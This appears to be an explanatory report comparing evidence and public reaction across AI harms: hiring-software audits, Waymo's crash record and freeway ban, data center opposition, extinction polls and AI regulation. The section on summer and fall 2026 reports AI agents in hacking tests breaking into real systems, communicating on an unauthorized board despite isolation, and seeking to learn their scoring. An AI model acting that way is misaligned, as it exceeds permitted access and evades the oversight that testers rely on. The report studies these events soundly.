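Although discrimination ranked low in YouGov's survey, people may still think automated hiring is harmful. The German public rated it a serious risk but thought it less likely than experts did, so people may not realize how much screening already happens.

In hiring, the employer and the vendor, like the applicants, may not know of a bias because they never measured it, whereas PFAS makers hid what they knew. Disclosure laws are meant to force someone to check for bias.

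New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity each year. Employers must also publish a summary and notify candidates. But the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, weighs the score above every other factor, or uses it to overrule human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools qualify. An early study of 391 employers found 18 published audits.

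The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was "ineffective." The city relied on complaints, but its hotline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring software. City staff found one problem when they reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city has agreed to most of the recommended fixes, and New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

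Even with better enforcement, the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge a vendor's data from many employers, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. This kind of averaging made the pymetrics results look acceptable.

Colorado has produced no evidence so far because its 2024 AI Act, which covered high-stakes decisions in areas such as jobs and housing, never took effect. Lawmakers replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts on January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The AI company xAI had sued over the original law in April, and enforcement is on hold (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The attorney general has said that early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations." Businesses object that this promise isn't binding, and the US Chamber of Commerce wants at least twelve months to comply once the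 rules are final (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). A focus on intentional violations would miss most of the problem, since a vendor can produce a biased ranking unintentionally.

### Compared with human screeners

Screening software should be judged only on the harm it adds to what would happen without it, and people discriminate too. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers matched résumés and found that white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. Callback rates were about 25% for white-sounding names and 23% for Black-sounding ones, a Black-to-white ratio of 0.92. The pooled ratio at pymetrics was 0.90.

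The two ratios measure different things. The invented applicants were designed to be equally qualified, so the gap between them is due to discrimination, while part of the pymetrics gap could reflect real differences in fit. Some of the 108 companies also used software. Still, the comparison is not evidence that software is far worse on average.

Bommasani and colleagues did find one clear difference. Failures at pymetrics clustered on the same people, whereas in the experiment with invented applications, rejections by different companies were statistically independent, so an applicant ignored by one company still had a fresh chance at the next. A widely used model can block someone at many employers at once, which a single prejudiced manager cannot do.

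Software is also easier to test for bias than recruiters are. Researchers can change only the name on a résumé and run it through a program thousands of times. Studies that did this with language models found that names signaling race or sex shifted the results, according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026). A vendor that finds such a bias can correct it for every customer, which is much harder to do with thousands of individual recruiters.

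The average pymetrics job drew about 2,400 applications. Without software, a recruiter might read the first hundred to arrive, or call people whom current employees recommend, instead of reading every application carefully. Those habits can favor some groups as well.

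## Robotaxis and data centers

Driverless cars and data centers are easier for the public to see than the software that ranks job applicants, and both provoked strong reactions in November 2026. Voters in many towns rejected data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind AI and most other online services. Eight days later, California barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways.

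The two cases help separate novelty from other causes of alarm. Robotaxis are new, but so far they seem to crash less often than the drivers they replace. Data centers have existed for decades, and people who live beside a new one can be harmed by it.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, estimates that road crashes killed 36,640 people in the United States in 2025. That is about 100 people a day, or 1.10 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* puts deaths in the first quarter of 2026 at 7,770, which is 4.3% fewer than a year earlier.

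Waymo's robotaxis now provide more than half a million rides a week. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is a long record for a robotaxi company, but it is short for judging rare events, since Americans together drive that far about every 43 minutes. Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that counts every crash its cars were in, whoever caused it.

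| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Someone died or had a serious injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

At the human rate, the same driving would have produced 841 more injury crashes. The gap is widest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It is much narrower for rear-end crashes (88 against 169), possibly because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

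The two columns come from different records. Companies that run automated cars must report their crashes to NHTSA, including minor ones. For human drivers, Waymo uses police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the same areas, limited to passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo raises the human injury rate because police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes. In calculating the human rate, it also gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its own cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes.

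Without the first adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. In the airbag comparison, which doesn't use that adjustment, Waymo's rate is 82% lower. The human baseline varies widely by city, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86. The estimated advantage in any one city therefore depends heavily on an accurate baseline.

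Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but its methods have passed peer review and anyone can download the data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, has also done an outside check. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers reviewed each crash report and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in all crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

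Other weaknesses remain:

- The human figures include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat.
- Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles.
- It doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.
- It pools years of different software versions. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, makes this objection in Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.
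- The cars stay on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes, and none of its main cities gets much snow.

Deaths are too rare to compare. At the national rate, about three deaths would occur in 271 million miles, and a fleet no safer than average would have none over that distance about 5% of the time. Waymo doesn't publish a comparison for deaths alone.

These problems make the exact size of the advantage uncertain but are unlikely to remove it, since the human injury rate would have to be more than five times too high. The result covers only one company, though. Other robotaxi firms must report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS concluded that the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

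### The construction zones

On April 19, 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned roadworks, eight days after another car had done the same. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo stopped driving on freeways and recalled the software in all 3,871 cars that could use them without a driver. By June 29, all of them had received an update, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

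The problem continued after the update. On November 5, three cars entered a closed section of U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Video of an officer swerving in front of the car spread widely, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

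On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety." The department said they had repeatedly entered areas where crews were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has fixed the fault. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other cities. It said there were no injuries or collisions in the Route 101 closure, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents."

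Human drivers also drive into work zones by mistake, and crashes in American work zones kill roughly 900 people a year. No state has responded by banning human drivers from freeways. At first glance, this looks like a clear case of people punishing a new technology for mistakes they tolerate from human drivers.

One fact against that reading is that Waymo's safety comparison excludes freeways, so it gives no direct evidence about them. California left the cars on city streets, where the evidence in their favor is good, and removed them from freeways, where direct evidence is missing.

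Robotaxis in a fleet also share faults. Suppose 4,000 drivers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading a new kind of sign. About four will misread it, and one driver's mistake is little evidence about the rest. Now suppose 4,000 robotaxis run the same program, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the program misreads the sign. The expected number of mistakes is still four, but either every car makes the mistake or none does. If one car misreads the sign, the other 3,999 probably will too.

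Real robotaxis fall between these extremes, because each car meets a slightly different scene. But seven cars entering closed lanes on one day looks much more like the second case. In August 2025, a software release changed how Waymo's cars predicted the movements of other road users. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus started driving again while its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists all 3,067 cars with that software as defective. The fault led to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

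An incident with no injuries can therefore have high signal value, which researchers found in accidents that suggested a fault could recur. Waymo seems to reason the same way. It recalled its software for handling school buses after its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. In April, a single empty car's encounter with an impassable flooded road led to another recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*.

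Because the cars share one program, their faults are also quicker to correct. Waymo updated every car with the school bus fault within 12 days, and no one could correct a country's human drivers that fast. This is the best argument for leniency, but it is weaker for construction zones, where California acted only after a fleet-wide update had failed to stop the cars from driving in. A human driver who kept entering closed lanes after a warning could lose their license.

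Stricter treatment becomes harder to justify when it extends to places where the cars have a good record. Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if they are to expand. Suppose regulators had kept them off city streets until they had a tenth of the human rate of injury crashes:

- Human drivers: 377 injury crashes per 100 million miles
- Waymo now: 67
- The tenfold standard: 38

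Every 100 million miles of waiting would lead to about 310 more injury crashes. Once the cars met the standard, they would have 29 fewer injury crashes over the same distance than Waymo's cars have now. The calculation assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving and that Waymo's figures are right. The gap between 310 and 29 is large enough that these assumptions could be well off without changing the answer.

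### Opposition to data centers

American voters' support for building data centers across the country fell from 65% in March 2025 to about 36% in April 2026, while opposition rose from 14% to 53% (Change Research, 2026). During that time, large construction projects by Meta, Google, Amazon and others became visible in communities around the country.

The share of respondents opposed to new data centers in their own area also rose, from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. Estimates from other polls range from under half to three-quarters.

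| Poll, 2026 | Oppose one nearby |
|---|---|
| Gallup, March | 71% |
| University of Virginia, June | 65% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 61% |
| ITIF and Public First, August | 46% |
| Heatmap, August (registered voters) | 75% |

Some of the spread comes from wording. Gallup asked about AI data centers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), and the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) also mentioned AI in its question. The Heatmap figure comes from TechRadar. ITIF, a think tank that wants more data centers, reported the lowest figure in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). Even there, data centers ranked last among ten kinds of local development, well behind power plants.

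Dread is a poor explanation for opposition to data centers. Few people think a data center might explode or contaminate a county, yet Gallup found far more opposition to a local data center than to a local nuclear plant, the classic dreaded hazard in the risk surveys of the 1970s.

Newness, or at least the association with AI, explains some of the opposition to data centers. ITIF's survey asked whether America should build more of them and varied their stated purpose. When the purpose was online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42% were in favor and 24% against. When it was training AI models, 31% were in favor and 33% against, though the buildings would look much the same from outside. But people may object to AI because they expect it to take jobs rather than because it is unfamiliar.

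Seb Wride of the pollster Public First concluded from these answers that opposition is rising because people are more concerned about AI in general, but Annenberg's results suggest otherwise. Between its two surveys, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country was essentially unchanged (42%, then 39%), while opposition to local data centers rose 12 points. Heavy AI users were also about as opposed (60%) as people who never used AI (64%), although they were far more optimistic about AI overall. Unease about AI probably makes data centers less popular, but it doesn't explain why opposition jumped in the spring of 2026.

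On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to CNBC's count in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Its one win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Citizens had started more than half of the measures, and 77% of all the votes went against data centers (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

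In most towns that hold such a vote, people are already angry, so 77% overstates national opposition. But data centers also mattered in statewide races. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. One research group projects that the exemption will cost about $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes Democratic candidates for many other Texas offices who also campaigned on data centers.

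### What data centers cost their neighbors

Of the harms from data centers, higher electricity costs are the easiest to measure in dollars. PJM, the grid operator for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is high. For the year that began in June 2025, those payments came to $14.7 billion. The grid's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of this to data centers, including some that were only planned. The data center share is about $140 per person in the region, though businesses pay part of it.

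Nationally, however, economists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. The two findings are compatible because a large new customer helps pay for existing wires and power plants when a grid has capacity to spare, but when it has none, everyone bids for the same scarce supply. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the legislature's auditors estimated in 2024 that data centers could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

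A data center's air pollution depends on where its power comes from. The Virginia auditors thought backup diesel generators did little harm because they rarely run. Gas turbines that run all the time are a bigger concern. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran turbines at its data center for months before it had a county air permit. The city's tests found no dangerous levels of pollution, but they didn't measure ozone, one of the pollutants residents were worried about. Nationally, Shaolei Ren and colleagues estimated in 2024 that pollution linked to data centers could cause up to about 1,300 early deaths a year by 2030. Road crashes kill that many Americans in 13 days. Much of the pollution would come from distant power plants, so many of the people it harmed would live far from any data center.

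When the University of Virginia asked opponents of data centers to explain their views, the word they used most was "water." American data centers used about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. That is about 50 gallons per American for the year, less than the average American uses at home in a day. But a site that evaporates a million gallons a day uses as much as about 12,000 people do at home, which can strain the supply of a small town in a dry area. Most data centers in Virginia used no more water than a large office building, but a few used far more.

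Noise has the least data. Cooling fans make a constant low hum, and about a third of Virginia's data centers stood near homes. People next door hear the hum every night, though it may go unnoticed a mile away.

Companies have built many more data centers since these studies came out, so totals are now higher. The estimates for the 2030s also depend on how many of the planned data centers companies build. But it is fairly clear that the harms are generally small when averaged over the country, except perhaps for electricity, and can be severe for a few people.

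Most Americans who oppose a data center in their area are therefore reacting to effects they expect, which go beyond higher bills. In a November 2025 survey, 66% thought a local data center would raise electricity prices and 58% thought it would increase pollution. Yet people's views of its effect on quality of life mattered nearly three times as much to their support as any other factor, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). Someone who already dislikes a project may say it will spoil the town, so this doesn't show whether the dislike or the expectation came first.

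*Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which support for a nearby data center fell from 37% to 23% if it would add $5 a month to people's energy bills. When the University of Virginia asked people who didn't support one what one-time tax rebate would change their minds, the median answer was $10,000, and about 22% wanted more than $1 million. An extra $5 a month would take 167 years to add up to $10,000. People name high prices when the offer is hypothetical, but a gap this large suggests that the bill is a small part of their objection.

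### Consent and the power to refuse

Unlike Waymo's passengers, pedestrians and other drivers don't choose to share the road with a robotaxi, but they never chose to share it with drunk drivers either. On city streets, robotaxis appear to lower the risk that strangers impose on them. A data center puts a new burden on its neighbors, who would get most of its benefits even if it were built somewhere else, because those benefits go to internet users everywhere. Neighbors can therefore reasonably object to a data center even if they use a chatbot every day.

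Both hazards also have an identifiable owner and an authority that can restrict them. A state agency changed Waymo's permit six days after the cars entered the roadworks in Burlingame. Local governments control land use, and in many places residents can force a vote. Job applicants, by contrast, can't tell which vendor scored them, and no town can hold a ballot on résumé software. This difference explains the speed of the response in each case better than novelty or burden does.

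Reacting to what people can see also leads to mistakes. A robotaxi trying to pass a police car makes a striking video, but nobody can film the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars appear to have avoided, so regulators who responded only to footage would misjudge how safe robotaxis are on city streets.

Local votes have a different flaw, since they protect only the places that organize. Mahoney notes that data centers are more likely to be in communities of color, and that much of the current movement grew out of the campaign by Black residents of Memphis against xAI. A town that votes down a data center spares its own residents the noise and the turbines, but if demand for computing stays the same, the developer will look for another site and may well choose one where the neighbors have less power to refuse.

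## Loss of control and human extinction

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot stop or correct. Critics who say the public worries about science fiction usually mean the extreme version, in which such systems kill everyone. Some people already live near data centers, but nobody has yet experienced a loss of control or died from one. If concern followed exposure alone, hardly anyone would worry about loss of control.

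### One question, repeated since 2023

Many people worry, but tracking a trend requires asking the same question more than once. YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth."

| When | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 19% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | not reported | 36% |
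| March 2025 | not reported | 37% |
| June 2025 | 16% | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 18% | 45% |

YouGov (2023) polled 20,810 adults for the first row, and a YouGov poll that November had 1,989 respondents. The late-2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, the next two from YouGov (2025) and the last from YouGov (2026). The later polls had about 1,100 respondents each, which gives a margin of error of about four points. The ten-point fall between April 2023 and late 2024 is too large to be chance, but the six-point rise in the spring of 2025 might be partly chance. By April 2026 concern was within a point of its April 2023 level.

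Pew's measure of general worry about AI, which McClain and Park report, barely changed between 2023 and 2024, while fear of extinction was falling.

The fall in concern could be novelty wearing off, since ChatGPT was only four months old in April 2023. But concern rose again as chatbots became ordinary. In late 2024, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were also more worried about extinction (49%) than the public as a whole (36%).

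The April 2023 figure may have been unusually high for other reasons. An open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems had been in the news for less than two weeks. The extinction question was also the last of three in that poll, as YouGov explained, so the earlier questions may have affected the answers. Even then, at least four other possible causes of human extinction worried more people than AI did.

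### The summer and fall of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

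Anthropic disclosed four similar cases between July 30 and September 9. Its Claude models had been told during tests that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic concluded in a September assessment that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

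These incidents meet half of the definition of loss of control. The agents did things the testers hadn't intended, but people could still stop them. The agents were taking hacking tests, so a break-in is less surprising than it would be from a program that books flights. Still, the incidents have high signal value because models from four companies made the same kind of mistake, so a single careless laboratory is unlikely to be the explanation.

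The warnings grew louder in September. On September 8, researcher David Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest and wrote that there would "soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything," according to Lost Coast Outpost's *POLL! Are You Worried That A.I. Might Kill Us All?* (2026). A week later, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* that fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging. In *Parents confront a new fear*, Shammas (2026) described a mother who stopped in her tracks while scrolling through insiders' warnings on the way home from her children's elementary school.

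The heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, were among those who raised the alarm and called for slower development. A warning from manufacturers is unusual, since the companies behind leaded gasoline and PFAS had reassured the public or kept quiet. The warning carries some weight because slower development could cost these companies money, though it could also protect those already in front from newer rivals. About half of Americans think the leaders sincerely believe their warnings that AI could kill humanity, and 26% think the warnings are marketing, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

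On September 14, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax," the Associated Press reported. That week, Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen said the country should "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime (Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026)).

### What the September polls asked

Several pollsters went into the field that month, each with a different question.

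| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 13–15 | The risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 63% see at least a moderate risk, including 17% who call it almost certain |
| CBS News, published September 18 | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most Americans worry about it |
| Quinnipiac, published September 30 | Future AI that could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned, including 38% very concerned |

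Anadolu Agency reported the Politico results, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's 73% is far above the 45% YouGov found in April, probably in part because Quinnipiac's question was easier to agree with. Someone who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster can agree that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival and still doubt that it "will" end the human race.

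The answer options matter as well. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 98% of respondents gave an answer, while 18% of those in YouGov's April poll said they weren't sure. Excluding them raises YouGov's figure from 45% to about 55% (45 ÷ 82), which could account for about ten of the 28 points between the two polls.

A reader of the online post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* noticed that YouGov's wording is ambiguous. Some people may take "how concerned are you" to ask how likely extinction is, while others may take it to ask how terrible it would be. In early 2026 YouGov also asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. Since AI is a technology, that figure should be at least as high as the one for AI, but it was four points lower. The difference is small enough to be chance, and a gap of a few points means little when the wording changes.

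Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. About half (52%) chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The poll came out after two months of news about rogue agents, when concern about them should have been highest. In the same poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, so the news doesn't seem to have made people more pessimistic about the AI they use.

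### Why liberals and conservatives moved apart

YouGov's series shows one large change by the fall of 2026, a rise in concern among liberals. According to *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of the population, their 19-point rise alone would add about five points to the national figure.

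Novelty can't explain the gap, because AI is about equally new to both groups. The same incidents were also in the news for both. People often take their views on complicated subjects from politicians they trust, and by September liberals were hearing Democrats call for safeguards while conservatives heard the president dismiss the danger. An availability cascade can work this way, though this one seems to be mainly within one political camp.

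The timing somewhat supports this explanation. In YouGov's poll of March and April 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned about extinction, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. In mid-September, 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Party, ideology and past votes are different measures, so the comparison is rough, but the sides seem to have been much closer in the spring.

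People may also respond to who is giving the warning. In *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious showed respondents an argument based on the warnings of Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

Liberals' concern may have risen because they are following their political side. Or they may reason that a dangerous technology is more dangerous under a government they don't trust to control it, which is sensible if their view of the government is right. The polls don't show which explanation is correct.

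The division is also far from complete, since even most Trump voters see at least a moderate risk. Ortutay and Sanders found that few Americans think either party handles AI better than the other, although 67% disapprove of how Trump has handled it.

### Why so few people rank it first

Concern about extinction has not made AI a leading political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an online magazine, ran between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

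A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. About 2% thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among voters who didn't expect it, about 5% ranked AI that high. Rounding makes the 7% and 5% figures uncertain, but voters who think AI will probably end humanity seem hardly more likely to vote on the issue than those who don't.

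Some of these voters probably don't mean it literally. The German public, too, rated the destruction of humanity as less risky than hiring software. Others may think extinction is likely only in several hundred years, since the figure has no date. Some who expect it soon may see no candidate offering to prevent it, so they vote on rents or health care, where they think a vote will help.

Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. The Argument's poll provides some evidence for this. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers already encounter the most AI. By this account, concern becomes political once people are exposed to AI. But the poll predates the July break-ins, and the ranking may have changed since.

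Many people also support AI safety measures, even though the public gives these risks low priority. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. 30% wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Engagious's respondents backed six policies, including a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

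Whether rogue AI crowds out attention to everyday harms depends on what counts as attention. Rogue AI has drawn news coverage, and people say they worry about it, but it has changed few votes. In experiments, extinction headlines did not make individual readers care less about present harms.

### The argument from expected loss

Some people think that loss of control deserves a high priority even if it is unlikely, because so many people would die. The argument multiplies the two:

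expected deaths a year = yearly chance of extinction × 8 billion people

As with CFCs and COVID-19, death records would come too late to help. But we can solve the formula in reverse to find how likely extinction would have to be to match a harm with a known death toll.

| Harm | Deaths a year | Yearly chance of extinction with the same expected toll |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, worldwide | 3.5 million | 1 in 2,300 |
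| Suicide, worldwide | 700,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Fine particles above WHO's level, EU | 239,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Road crashes, United States | 36,640 | 1 in 218,000 |

A yearly chance of 1 in 2,300 adds up to about 2% over fifty years. By this argument, someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will kill everyone by the 2070s should worry about it as much as about lead exposure worldwide.

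Some forecasters do give numbers of that size. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI specialists and "superforecasters," people with excellent forecasting records. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Spread evenly over 78 years, these probabilities come to about 3 million and 390,000 expected deaths a year, both more than the EU's annual death toll from fine particles.

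The first weakness is in the probabilities. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of eight, and months of exchanging arguments did little to narrow the gap. Both groups also answered before ChatGPT came out, so their estimates would probably be different today.

No formula can reliably estimate the chance of human extinction from AI using past data. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of an event that has occurred k times in n trials as (k + 1)/(n + 2). It works for a new vehicle because each trip is a trial. For extinction, n could be the four years since ChatGPT appeared, which gives a yearly chance of 1 in 6, or the roughly 300,000 years that humans have existed, which gives about 1 in 300,000. Neither estimate is reliable, because the first treats four years without extinction as nearly all the evidence and the second includes hundreds of thousands of years without computers.

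Leaving the risk out of a ranking because nobody can measure it isn't neutral either, since it treats the probability as zero. To use the table, a planner doesn't need to know the exact chance of extinction, only whether it is plausibly above 1 in 11,000 a year.

The other main objection is that any harm can be ranked first if someone describes it as large enough. Suppose a stranger threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless you hand over your wallet. If the chance that the threat is real is one in a billion, the expected loss is 1,000 lives, so under the formula you should pay. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Nobody should pay, because no evidence supports the one-in-a-billion estimate, and the next stranger can always name a bigger number.

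Arguments about AI most resemble Pascal's mugging when they include the trillions of people who might be born in the future. Counting only people alive now limits the loss to eight billion lives, so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of eight. Requiring evidence that the harm could happen also helps avoid the problem. AI agents have now acted against their operators' intentions, which is evidence of a kind the stranger in Pascal's mugging doesn't provide. But nuclear war and engineered pandemics also meet this requirement, so the argument gives no reason to put AI ahead of them.

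A large risk also doesn't justify spending unless the money reduces it. Suppose a $100 million program lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten million. It saves 800 lives in expectation, at $125,000 each, which is cheap compared with most safety rules. If it lowers the chance by only one in a billion, it saves eight lives at $12.5 million each. No experiment could tell these two programs apart, and a badly designed program might raise the risk, for example by slowing careful companies while careless ones catch up.

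### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

All of these calculations treat extinction as a single event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that an AI catastrophe could also build up gradually. In what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, a system far more capable than people abruptly overpowers them. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs, weaken the institutions that hold a society together until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from.

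A simplified case shows how ordinary harms could combine into an extreme one. Suppose a country can cope if its power grid, banks or communications fail, but not if all three fail in the same year. If each independently has a 1% chance of failing that year, the chance of a triple failure is one in a million (0.01³). If cheap AI-assisted attacks raise each chance to 5%, a triple failure becomes 125 times as likely (0.05³, or 125 in a million), although each individual risk has risen only fivefold. The increase is larger still if one attack can bring down several systems together.

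On this view, exotic and everyday risks do not always compete for attention, because work on fraud or network security also lowers the chance of catastrophe. The public's worries fit the accumulative view better than the decisive one. In YouGov's poll of March and April 2026, 57% were very concerned that AI would reduce human oversight of decisions, more than three times the share who were very concerned about extinction. Gradually losing oversight of decisions about hiring, medical coverage or policing is also a loss of human control, even if no AI system rebels.

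Under this distinction, almost any harm can count as a step toward the end of humanity, and a claim that broad is hard to test. Anyone who makes it about a particular harm should specify which institution the harm weakens, how quickly, and what shock would then cause a collapse. Banks replace stolen money and engineers patch hacked software, so harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people can fix them. Researchers could measure whether they do, but they mostly cannot measure the chance of a sudden takeover. Even a collapse that ruined a country would fall far short of killing everyone, so evidence that institutions are deteriorating is weak evidence for extinction.

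## What regulators have put first

Lawmakers have written AI laws against both sudden catastrophes and everyday harms. By December 5, 2026, European and Californian rules on catastrophic risk had taken effect, while Europe had delayed its rules on hiring and credit software by 16 months. European officials proposed the hiring rules in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so this timing is weaker evidence that law follows novelty than it looks.

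| Rule | Harm it addresses | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned practices | Social scoring, manipulation, fake sexual images and others | In force, most since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk duties | Unfair or unsafe decisions in hiring, credit, schooling and products | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: duties for the most capable general-purpose models | "Systemic" risks, four of them named in a voluntary code | In force since August 2025 |
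| California SB 53 | Disasters that one AI incident causes | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Suicide and harm to minors through companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk from the most powerful models | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Catastrophic risk from the most powerful models | Signed July 2026 |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Dangerous advanced models | Proposed in Congress |

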